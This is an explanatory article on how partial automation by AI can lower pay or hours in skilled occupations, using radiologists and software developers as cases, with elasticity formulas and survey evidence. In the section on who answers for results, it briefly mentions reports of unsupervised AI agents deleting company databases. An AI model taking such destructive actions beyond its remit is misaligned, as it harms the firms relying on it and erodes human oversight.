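# Partial automation of skilled work: how pay can fall while jobs remain

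## What does it mean to automate part of a skilled job?

Partial automation means that machines or software take over some of an occupation's tasks while people still do the rest. The occupation usually survives, but pay has risen in some partly automated occupations and fallen by tens of percent in others.

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the newsletter aleximas, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 radiology AI tools. Suppose a radiologist works 40 hours a week: 20 reading scans, 8 dictating and correcting reports, 5 talking to the doctors who ordered the scans, 3 with patients, 2 managing staff and 2 keeping up with research. The hospital then installs software that clears the obviously normal scans and drafts the reports. Reading drops to 14 hours and reports to 4, so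 the same week's work now takes 30 hours.

The software's capabilities alone do not determine what happens to the other ten hours or to the radiologist's pay. With the same software, the hospital could send more scans, employ three radiologists instead of four, or pay each of them for a shorter week. It could also change nothing and have better-rested doctors.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

The economists Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." This view is useful because technology rarely replaces a whole job at once. It replaces activities, and the same activity can be part of many jobs. The usual inventory for the United States is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that divides work into about 2,000 detailed activities, from preparing research reports to driving trucks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026),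 Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important activities for their occupation, and the average worker ticked 4.7 of them.

A list of a job's tasks doesn't show how they depend on one another. A radiologist who reads scans perfectly but never phones the surgeon, for example, does less of the job than a count of completed tasks would suggest. The share of hours that software saves is therefore a poor guide to the share of the job's value that it takes over. Automating some tasks can even make a worker more valuable, because a worker with fewer tasks can do the remaining ones better.

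The bundle of tasks in a job also changes as AI tools arrive. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a March 2026 survey in which 27 percent of employed people who used AI for work said it had replaced existing tasks, and 21 percent said it had created new ones. The changes are uneven within a job. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent AI users tell Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

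### Exposure, use and automation

It may be true that AI could help with a radiologist's reports, that the radiologist uses AI for them, or that AI produces them without a person. These are different claims, and confusing them causes a good deal of alarm and some complacency.

Exposure scores address the first claim, though some newer indices also draw on actual use. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. It counts a task as exposed if a tool built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. A score of 80 percent for an occupation therefore means that such tools could at least halve the time needed for 80 percent of its tasks,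 not that 80 percent of the work is about to disappear.

The scores are also fragile. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that the scores describe a model from early 2023, and that when other researchers applied the same rules with three newer models as judges, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Eloundou and colleagues themselves warned that if jobs do not break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated."

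Actual use follows exposure only loosely. Across occupations, Bick and colleagues find that the various exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in who uses generative AI. Predicted use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants was 61 percent, but actual use is 16.8 percent, according to Equitable Growth's column on the same survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of that gap. Workers may also not use AI for a suitable task because they lack access, because fitting the tool into existing systems costs too much, or because nobody wants it, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes. Use can also exceed predictions. Among computer and office machine repairers, 75.7 percent use AI, roughly double what common scores predict.

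Estimates of how much people use AI at work depend heavily on the question asked. In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Bick and colleagues estimate that 45 percent of US workers used it on the job in May 2026, up from 33 percent in August 2024. In the euro area, the share doubled in two years to 52 percent, according to European Central Bank research described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026).

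Counting hours gives a much smaller number. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used AI in 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The euro-area estimate of time saved is higher, at about 3.8 percent. These figures are rough because people estimate their own time, and some will not notice AI built into other software.

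Averages also hide how uneven the use and benefits of AI are. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 US workers and found that 8 percent of them account for half of all the hours saved. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but for every task, at least 30 percent of the people who do it don't use AI.

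Automation in the strict sense is rarer. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks. The share who said that AI did most or all of the work was highest for designing software, at 10 percent, and below 7 percent for every other task. Even in these cases a person sets the task and usually looks at the result. But *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) also reports that 20 percent said AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor, so a worker's own job can stay whole while the work they used to pass to other people disappears.

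These shares may not stay small for long. In a survey covered in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), more than a third of the respondents, all users of its Claude models, expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Claude users are far more likely than other workers to be in computing.

Early in 2026, it was hard to see how the hours already saved had affected firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Some of the saved time may be turning into more work. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66 percent of workers say their employer now expects more from them, compared with 25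 percent where only a few people use it.

### Too many hours on offer

Whether that extra work exists, and at what pay, depends on demand and supply. Labour demand is the number of hours employers want to buy at each rate of pay, and labour supply is the number of hours qualified people offer at each rate. An elasticity measures how strongly buyers or workers respond to price, and two elasticities matter for partial automation.

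The price elasticity of demand, written η (eta), is the percentage by which purchases of a product rise when its price falls by 1 percent. If the price of reading a scan falls by 10 percent and hospitals order 8 percent more readings, η is 0.8.

The supply elasticity of an occupation, written ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the amount of labour workers offer falls when pay falls by 1 percent. If radiologists' pay falls by 10 percent and they offer 2 percent fewer hours, ε is 0.2. A low ε is plausible for people who have trained for many years in something that few other employers pay for.

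Suppose a region has 100 of these radiologists, who together offer 4,000 hours a week at $200 an hour. Before the software arrives, hospitals buy all of those hours. Afterwards, the same scans take 3,000 hours. If the whole saving goes into the price, a reading costs 25 percent less, and with η at 0.8 the hospitals order 20 percent more readings, which take 3,600 hours. At $200 an hour, the radiologists therefore offer 400 more hours a week than the hospitals want to buy.

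This is an oversupply of labour, meaning that qualified people offer more hours at the old rate of pay than employers want. It need not mean unemployment, because the same 400 excess hours can show up in quite different ways.

| How the surplus appears | Radiologists at work | Weekly hours each | Hourly pay | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | 97 | 40 | $170 | Everyone who stays; three leave |
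| Shorter hours | 100 | 36 | $200 | Everyone, through a smaller weekly cheque |
| Fewer jobs | 90 | 40 | $200 | The ten who lose their posts |
| Less hiring | 90, after two and a half years | 40 | $200 | Newly trained radiologists who find no opening |

The lower-pay row assumes that hospitals would want 3,880 hours at $170, and that with ε at 0.2, a 15 percent pay cut leads three radiologists to leave. The less-hiring row assumes that four people retire each year and the hospitals replace none of them. Real cases combine all of these outcomes, in proportions that depend a great deal on how easily workers can leave. Only the dismissals would show up promptly in unemployment figures, so someone who looked there for the effects of the software could miss a 15 percent pay cut.

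### Whose pay, and compared with what?

A pay cut can be hard to see because pay can fall by one measure and not by another. Nominal pay is the amount of money a worker receives, real pay is that amount adjusted for inflation, and relative pay is pay compared with that of other workers.

Suppose the radiologists' weekly pay stays at $8,000 for nine years while prices rise by 2.5 percent a year. Prices end up about 25 percent higher, so $8,000 buys what $6,400 bought at the start. Real pay has fallen by a fifth without any announced cut. If other workers' pay grew by 3.5 percent a year over the same period, the radiologists' pay has fallen by about 27 percent relative to theirs.

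Pay can also rise by one measure and fall by another. If the radiologists had received raises of 3 percent a year over those nine years, their pay would have risen 30 percent before inflation and about 4 percent after it, but fallen about 4 percent relative to everyone else's.

The other mistake is to treat an occupation's average pay as the pay of its incumbents, the people who were in it at the start. The average also changes when people join or leave. If better software lets 50 newcomers join the 100 radiologists for $5,000 a week each, average pay drops from $8,000 to $7,000 although no incumbent's pay has fallen. Conversely, if half of the original 100 earn $10,000 and half earn $6,000, and 30 of the lower-paid half lose their jobs, the average rises to about $8,860 although nobody's pay has risen.

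Autor and Thompson compare two real occupations over roughly four decades of computerisation in the United States. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their number grew by 175 percent, and accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Autor and Thompson argue that the influx of newcomers pushed down the pay of existing inventory clerks, which is likely. But nearly two-thirds of inventory clerks' jobs at the end of the period were additional ones, so the 13 percent fall is not enough to show what happened to somebody who was already counting stock in 1980. The 39 percent rise also leaves out the accounting clerks who had to leave the occupation. To learn what happened to these workers, researchers have to follow the same people over time, including after they leave the occupation.

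### What decides the outcome

What happens to the radiologist with ten spare hours depends less on how capable the software is than on several other factors. The first is how many more scans hospitals order when each reading gets cheaper. If the extra scans don't fill the week, it matters whether radiologists can use their training in other work that pays nearly as well, or have to compete with one another. It also matters whether the software took the routine scans or the puzzling ones. If it took the puzzling ones, people who could never have done the job before, such as general practitioners or technicians, may now be able to do it, provided licensing rules let them. The last factor is how much of the hospital's savings radiologists can claim once the hospital can credibly tell them that it needs them less.

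## How much human work is still wanted when software does part of the job?

Suppose for now that hourly pay stays the same, so employers can change only the number of hours they buy. Software that takes over part of a job reduces the hours needed to make each unit of the product. It also makes each unit cheaper, so customers buy more units, which increases the hours needed.

### Fewer hours per unit, more units sold

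Let the software remove a fraction a of the hours that go into each unit, whether the unit is a scan reading or a tax return. Assume that the software is free, that labour is the whole cost, and that competition makes sellers cut the price as far as the cost falls. Hours per unit drop to (1 − a) of the old level, and so does the price. If the price elasticity of demand η stays constant, customers then buy (1 − a)^(−η) times as many units. Multiplying hours per unit by units gives the hours wanted, as a share of the old level:

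(1 − a) × (1 − a)^(−η) = (1 − a)^(1 − η)

If software does 40 percent of the work (a = 0.4) and the price elasticity of demand, η, is 0.5, human hours fall by 23 percent, since 0.6^0.5 is about 0.77. If η is 1, the extra sales exactly offset the labor saved, and hours don't change. If η is 1.5, hours rise by 29 percent.

The earlier radiologist example multiplied a 25 percent price cut by η in one step, which works only for small changes. The formula splits the cut into many small ones and applies η to each in turn. It gives 3,776 hours a week instead of 3,600, still less than the 4,000 the radiologists offer, so a surplus remains.

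Labour is only part of the cost of most products. The price of a scan also covers the scanner, the building and the electricity. If labour makes up half the price, software that removes 40 percent of the hours cuts the price by only 20 percent. With a price elasticity of demand (η) of 1.5, customers then buy 40 percent more scans, and total hours fall by 16 percent (0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84). If labour had been the whole cost, hours would have risen by 29 percent.

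| Price elasticity of demand (η) | Change in hours if labour is the whole cost | Change in hours if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −23% | −33% |
| 1 | 0 | −25% |
| 1.5 | +29% | −16% |
| 2.3 | +94% | 0 |

So the familiar rule that automation adds jobs when η is above 1, which aleximas also gives, is right only where labour is the whole cost. Where labour is half the cost, η has to reach about 2.3 before hours hold steady. Hours end up lower if the software costs money. If its price takes half of the saving in the last example, customers pay 10 percent less and buy 17 percent more, and hours fall by 30 percent. If the seller keeps the whole saving as profit, sales don't rise and hours fall by the full 40 percent.

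The more of the work software does, the more η, the price elasticity of demand, matters. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent, which could grow to fill the day. If labour is the only cost and η is 1, the remaining work exactly fills the day because customers buy ten times as much. If η is 0.5, employers want about a third of the old hours.

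### Doing fewer tasks better

The formula assumes that the employer no longer needs the hours saved. But a worker might spend them on the rest of the job and do that part better. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models this possibility. The name comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 drew a lesson from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, caused by the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring. In this kind of production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of doing the others well.

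Suppose a worker has H hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is z times the hours spent on it. The worker splits the time evenly, so each task has quality m = zH/n. Output is the product of the task qualities, m^n.

Now software takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ. The worker spreads the same H hours over the remaining n − k tasks, and the quality of each rises by a factor of n/(n − k). Output, as a multiple of its old level, becomes

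(θ/m)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

The first factor is the effect of replacing the person's work with the machine's on the automated tasks. The second is the benefit of concentrating on fewer tasks. Output rises whenever

θ/m > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If software takes over two of a radiologist's five tasks, output rises as long as the software does those two at more than 46 percent of the radiologist's previous quality. If the software is as good as the radiologist was, output is 4.6 times its old level. If it is only 40 percent as good, output falls by 26 percent.

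A 4.6-fold gain from automating two tasks out of five looks suspiciously large. It assumes that two-thirds more time makes each remaining task two-thirds better, with no diminishing returns. If the extra time made each task only 11 percent better, the gain would be 37 percent. If the worker has no good use for the time, for example because a phone call to a surgeon can't usefully be made longer, output does not rise at all. The model's gain therefore depends on decent automated quality and on the worker being able to use the freed time in the same job.

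Pay can rise when the extra output is worth more than the software costs. Suppose the radiologist's readings used to bring in $1,200 a day, and software that is 60 percent as good as the radiologist on two of five tasks raises that to $2,000. If the hospital rents the software for $300 a day per task, or $600 in total, it has $1,400 left and can pay the radiologist up to $200 a day more than before. It doesn't have to, but it then risks losing the radiologist to a hospital that pays more.

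This calculation holds the price of a reading fixed, which is reasonable for one hospital. When every hospital installs the software, the price falls, and the number of radiologists depends on η again. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each learns to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs.

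Because task qualities multiply in the model, automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may therefore automate tasks in bundles instead of one at a time. The incentive is strongest for the last task. Spending $10 million to automate a task doesn't save the worker's salary if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it does if that task was the last one. This is why aleximas worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants. One reader of that newsletter predicted that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

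Firms can also redraw jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a firm can keep the top job intact and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. The assistant then has no tasks left, while the senior person gains from concentrating on fewer tasks.

### Spread thin or concentrated

If workers move their time to other tasks, software that does a lot of one task should hurt them less than software that does a little of everything. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give two examples. Automatic telephone switching took over most of the operator's job, and demand for operators fell sharply. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists takes over one narrow task and may raise demand for economists.

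In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested this on listed US companies between 2014 and 2023. They searched online résumés for people who had built AI applications for their employers, extracted about a million uses of AI from the job descriptions, and measured how closely the wording of each use matched the tasks of each occupation. For every job in every firm, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how unevenly that exposure was spread across them, which they call concentration.

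Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly could be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked at the universities each firm had hired from between 2005 and 2009. If those universities' graduates later went into AI work, the firm could find AI staff more easily, for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

Over five years, a job with average exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's employment. With average exposure held constant, one standard deviation more concentration raised the share by about 7.5 percent. Telemarketers and sales managers, for instance, had similar average exposure to customer-service applications, but sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

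The direction of both effects is more certain than their size. Without the university method, the estimated benefit of concentration shrinks to between 1.3 and 1.9 percent, and the estimated harm from average exposure to between 5.7 and 8.7 percent. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy measurement, which is plausible because many firms have only a few AI applications to measure.

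They also found that one standard deviation more AI adoption added 6.8 percentage points to a firm's employment growth over five years. Within firms, employment in the highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed ones, but the growth of the adopting firms slightly more than offset this. Because these results only compare jobs with other jobs and firms with other firms, they cannot show whether total employment rose or fell. A firm that grows by taking customers from its rivals adds jobs that the rivals lose.

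The study also does not settle the case of generative AI, because its data stop in 2023. Its employment estimates leave out computer occupations because many people in those jobs build the AI.

### Software developers as a test

AI use has spread furthest in those computer occupations. In early 2025 they accounted for more than a third of queries to Anthropic's Claude, though they make up 3.4 percent of the US workforce.

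Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that demand for software has so far grown faster than output per developer. The real output of software has grown by about 9.3 percent a year, while output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developers therefore rose, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

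These figures show that developers became more productive and more numerous at the same time, but they are not enough to estimate η. Companies buy more software when it gets cheaper, but also when their incomes grow or someone invents a new use for it. Bessen calls the recent figures only suggestive because they cover just three years.

The number of developers might also have grown faster without AI. *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board, covers a wider group of about 5.7 million "coders", including programmers, database administrators and some scientists. Employment in this group grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent afterwards.

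Part of that slowdown came from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculated what coder employment would have been if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Since ChatGPT's release, actual employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than that, leaving roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs after three years. Crane and Soto find no matching break in coders' average pay.

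Crane and Soto do not claim that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders probably work in other occupations, and some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to save work later. The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate, because in 2022 interest rates rose, the pandemic boom in online services faded and a tax change made software development more expensive. Crane and Soto's method removes shocks that affect a whole industry equally, but not shocks that affect coders in particular. When they widened or narrowed their definition of a coder, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

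If demand for software were strongly elastic and responded at once, faster productivity growth should have sped up hiring, but hiring slowed. Crane and Soto suggest a hopeful explanation, that businesses need time to find new uses for cheap code, so demand is likely to be more elastic in the long run than in the short run.

Another possibility is that code has become much cheaper and finished software has not. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone) produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but only 1.3 times as many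 releases, meaning packaged versions for people to use. The gain shrank at each stage in between, to 2.8 times as many saved changes, 2.5 times as many proposals for colleagues to review, and 1.5 times as many projects worked on.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate a low elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. In their model, if human effort at the next stage stays the same, more code can raise that stage's output only up to a limit. For example, if a 1 percent increase in code would at first raise output by half a percent, even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

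Making 1.3 times as many releases in the same working time means each release takes 23 percent fewer hours. If developers' time were the whole cost, the labour-demand formula implies that the hours wanted would fall by 12 percent with an η of 0.5 and rise by 14 percent with an η of 1.5. Both changes are far smaller than one might expect from a 17-fold increase in code.

The study's findings on demand are less encouraging for developers. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Customers may need time to discover the new apps, or the extra apps may be poor. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves or buy from specialist suppliers, which is a large part of the market.

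### Who decides, and who answers for the result

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think that the human part of software work will last. The two computer scientists describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People choose what to build, then design and write it, then test it, connect it to everything else and take responsibility when it breaks. AI has squeezed the middle layer, but writing code was never the whole job. Older studies put it at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of a developer's time. (As evidence they pair an eightfold rise in code with 30 percent more releases. In the GitHub study the eightfold rise belongs with 20 percent, which helps their case.)

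Narayanan and Kapoor expect the two outer layers, decisions and delivery, to remain human work as models improve. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it for that decision, so the advantage moves to choices that AI cannot yet make. Delivery stays human because customers, courts and regulators can insist on a person who answers for the product. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the lifting. But one crane operator replaces many people carrying bricks, so builders need as many workers as before only if they put up many more buildings.

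The argument about decisions holds only if there will always be another decision that people make better than software. The GitHub study gives some reason to doubt this. Autocomplete helped only with lines of code, the next tools edited whole files, and the latest submit complete changes for a colleague to review. By early 2026 none of these tools had reached the last two stages, projects and releases, but each generation had moved closer.

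Critics also object that human checking is expensive, so a firm that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases spread because such carelessness is rare, though they admit that nobody has good data on whether it is becoming more common. One dataset they cite suggests that checking is worth the expense. In it, volunteers who logged their sessions kept only 44 percent of the code that agents wrote, and largely unsupervised code introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate.

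Their argument is weaker when they extend the sandwich model to most knowledge work and point to radiologists, whose replacement people have wrongly predicted. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology is a poor guide to other work, partly because radiologists offer things that tests of AI miss, including bedside manner and "regulatory capture", or influence over the rules of their own trade. Software has few such barriers, which makes it the more informative case but also leaves developers with little other protection if the sandwich model turns out to be wrong.

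People might also create far more software without hiring engineers, as when a lawyer builds legal software with an AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because enthusiasts made the same promise for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and skilled judgment turned out to be the real barrier. Still, there are signs of newcomers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the number of developer accounts on GitHub grew by 13.7 million in a single quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024, though more accounts need not mean more usable software. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between engineers and other people who build software may be "semantic", since somebody will spend the time either way, but it matters to engineers whose customers now do the work themselves.

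### When customers have enough

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about jobs is that they think demand for software is far from its limit. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold. They contrast this with farming, where machines drastically cut the need for workers because people can eat only so much.

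Price cuts can greatly increase demand for a product for a long time and then have little effect. Bessen recounts that in the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. The price fell sharply, people bought far more cloth, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes and cloth already had many other uses. Further price cuts no longer raised sales much, so automation began to reduce textile employment. Employment in steel and car making also grew rapidly for decades before it stopped rising.

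This can happen even when each generation of machines saves the same share of labour. Suppose labour is an industry's only cost and each generation cuts the hours needed per unit by 40 percent. In the first generation, many people still can't afford the product and η is 1.5, so hours rise from 100 to 129. In the second, η is 1 and hours stay at 129. In the third, most people have what they want and η is 0.5, so hours fall back to 100, even though customers now buy 4.6 times as much as at the start. A worker who joined in the second generation could not have predicted this fall from the industry's history.

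Bessen thinks software could go the same way if people stopped wanting new or improved programs, though he doesn't expect that soon. Demand can also disappear without saturation, when AI gives customers what they used to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Both have laid off staff, more because AI made their products unnecessary than because it took over their employees' tasks.

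## When does the loss fall on pay, and when on jobs?

So far we have assumed that pay is fixed, so the whole surplus of radiologists' time is hours that hospitals don't buy. If pay can fall instead, it falls until hospitals want exactly the hours on offer. How far it has to fall depends on how many radiologists leave as it drops, which the supply elasticity ε measures.

### Letting pay move

As before, software removes a fraction a of the hours needed to produce each unit, labour is the only cost, and competition passes all savings on to customers. The new hourly pay, as a share of the old, is w, so w = 0.9 means a 10 percent cut.

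Each unit now takes (1 − a) of the old hours at w times the old pay, so its price is (1 − a)w of the old price. Customers buy ((1 − a)w)^(−η) times as many units. Multiplying by the hours per unit gives the hours employers want, as a share of the old level:

(1 − a) × ((1 − a)w)^(−η) = (1 − a)^(1 − η) × w^(−η)

The first factor on the right is the old formula for hours at unchanged pay. The second is the extra work that comes in because labour itself has become cheaper. Workers, meanwhile, offer w^ε of the hours they used to offer. Pay stops falling when the two sides match:

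w^ε = (1 − a)^(1 − η) × w^(−η)

Multiplying both sides by w^η gives w^(ε + η) = (1 − a)^(1 − η), and taking the root gives pay:

w = (1 − a)^((1 − η)/(ε + η))

Employment, measured in hours, is then w^ε.

Take the earlier example with a = 0.4 and η = 0.5, in which employers want 23 percent fewer hours at the old pay.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Hourly pay | Employment | Total earnings of the occupation |
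|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40% | 0 | −40% |
| 0.2 | −31% | −7% | −35% |
| 0.5 | −23% | −12% | −32% |
| 2 | −10% | −18% | −26% |
| Unlimited | 0 | −23% | −23% |

When ε is 0, nobody leaves, whatever happens to pay. Pay and hours per unit both drop to 0.6 of their old levels, so the price falls to 0.36 of its old level. Customers then buy 1.67 times as much, which takes the same total hours as before. Everyone keeps their job and produces two-thirds more, but earns 40 percent less.

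With ε at 0.2, pay in a skilled occupation falls by almost a third and employment by 7 percent. Normal retirement would cover the fall in employment within a few years, without any dismissals.

The last column shows that the occupation as a whole loses more when its members can't leave. The real difference is larger, because the column excludes what people who leave earn elsewhere.

Whether pay rises or falls depends only on whether η is above or below 1. The supply elasticity ε determines how much of the change falls on pay. If η is 1.5, the same software raises pay by 16 percent and employment by 3 percent when ε is 0.2, but pay by 8 percent and employment by 16 percent when ε is 2. Long training and strict licences keep ε low, so they make pay gains larger as well as pay losses.

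For the radiologists in the earlier example (a = 0.25, η = 0.8, ε = 0.2), the formula gives a pay cut of about 6 percent, and one radiologist in a hundred leaves. The 15 percent cut in the earlier table is based on the assumption that hospitals respond less to cheaper hours, as they would if pay made up only part of the price of a scan.

### What the formula leaves out

That last assumption matters a lot. If labour is half the cost of the product and the rest doesn't get cheaper, a pay cut lowers the price by much less, so it brings in much less work. With the same software and the same η of 0.5, pay falls by 17 percent and employment by 31 percent when ε is 2. When ε is 0.5, pay falls by 46 percent and employment by 26 percent. When ε is 0, no rate of pay clears the market, because even if radiologists worked for free, scans would not be cheap enough to create full-time work for them all.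 In practice, long before pay fell that far, hospitals would find other uses for the specialists, and the specialists would find other work.

The formula also assumes that all workers are alike and that the two elasticities stay constant however far pay moves. The second assumption is doubtful for a 40 percent cut. The formula leaves out less trained people who can enter the occupation because of the software, salaries that adjust slowly, and employers with enough power over pay to keep the savings. It also assumes that pay stays the same in the jobs people move to.

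### Why people stay when pay falls

A worker has a financial reason to leave when the next best job, after the cost of getting into it, pays more than staying. Years of specific training raise pay in one occupation but count for little in others, which creates a wide gap between a worker's current pay and what the next best job would pay. Economists call this gap a rent. A specialist who earns $200,000 and could earn $120,000 elsewhere can lose 40 percent of their pay before money alone is a reason to leave.

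Age matters because a new career needs time to pay for itself. Suppose pay in an occupation falls from $100,000 to $70,000, and another occupation pays $90,000 after two unpaid years of training that cost $30,000. A 55-year-old who retires at 65 would earn $700,000 by staying and $690,000 by switching. A 35-year-old with the same choice would be about $390,000 better off by switching. (Neither sum includes interest, which would favour staying.)

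Debts can prevent people from going two years without pay, even when doing so would be worth it. They can also lead people to work longer hours after a pay cut to keep up their monthly payments. This corresponds to a slightly negative ε in the formula. With ε at −0.1, the 40 percent cut in the top row becomes 47 percent.

Licences keep outsiders out of a profession, but they also make it hard to move between professions. A pharmacist who wants to become a dentist has to qualify all over again. People who leave early lose out on pensions that grow with years of service. A house and a partner's job keep people in one town, where there may be only one hospital. Some people like the work enough to do it for less pay.

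Few of these things hold back an 18-year-old who has not yet chosen an occupation. Much of the response to a pay cut therefore comes from people who never enter the occupation, and it takes as long as the training does. According to a National Academies workshop report on scientists and engineers, costly "retooling" and institutions that stop wages from moving can also make supply inelastic in the short run.

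### Published estimates

One way to measure how easily people could leave an occupation is to count how many do. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) uses German social security records to calculate the share of workers in each of 120 occupations who had moved to each of the others five years later. If many workers move between two occupations, many more probably find the two about equally attractive and would switch after a small change in pay.

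Flows give only the relative size of the elasticities. To get the absolute size, Böhm and colleagues compared pay growth with employment growth between 1985 and 2010. Because pay and the number of people entering an occupation affect each other, the study used only the part of pay growth predicted by the occupation's original mix of routine, manual and analytical tasks.

The average supply elasticity was 2.1. Elasticity was lowest, at 0.3, for a group of physicians, dentists, vets and pharmacists, and highest, at 3.8, for nursery teachers and medical receptionists. Occupations with more graduates, more analytical tasks, and stricter certification and regulation had lower elasticities.

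With a = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the formula gives a 27 percent fall in pay and a 9 percent fall in employment for doctors and pharmacists. At the average elasticity, pay falls 9 percent and employment falls 19 percent. Nine in ten of the German occupations had elasticities of roughly 1.4 or more, so the bottom rows of the table describe most occupations, and the rows with pay cuts of 23 percent or more describe a few strictly licensed professions.

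Older estimates are consistent with this. Freeman reviewed the research in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* and put the elasticity of supply to specific professions at about 2 to 3.

Supply may often be less elastic than this for people already in an occupation. The German figures cover moves over five years by men aged 25 to 59 in full-time work, and five years is a long time to wait for a surplus of workers to clear. The figures are also imprecise, because the margin of error on the number that scales them all puts the average elasticity anywhere between about 1 and 3.

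More important, people usually move to similar occupations, and demand for similar occupations tends to fall at the same time. Böhm and colleagues found that demand for German lorry and van drivers fell along with demand in the occupations they would most naturally have moved to. Drivers' pay fell sharply, while their share of employment hardly changed. Demand for assistants rose while it fell in similar occupations, so many people moved in and pay barely grew.

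The simple formula leaves out changes in demand for workers' alternative occupations, which probably matter for AI. A translator's most obvious alternatives include editing and copywriting, and the same language models can do parts of all three. In projections for the years after 2022, Böhm and colleagues assume that demand falls most in occupations where German experts thought technology could replace the largest share of tasks. In these projections, machine operators' pay drops substantially because demand for their closest alternatives falls too. Medical laboratory staff do better than the fall in demand for their own work would suggest, because many of them move into human medicine, which is growing, and this raises pay for those who remain.

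Estimates of demand are harder to use. Böhm and colleagues took a figure of about 1.8 to 2.1 from earlier research for how readily employers replace one occupation with another when relative pay changes. If that were η, software that did 40 percent of the work would raise pay by about 14 percent and employment by about a third in an average occupation, and all the results in the table would have the wrong sign.

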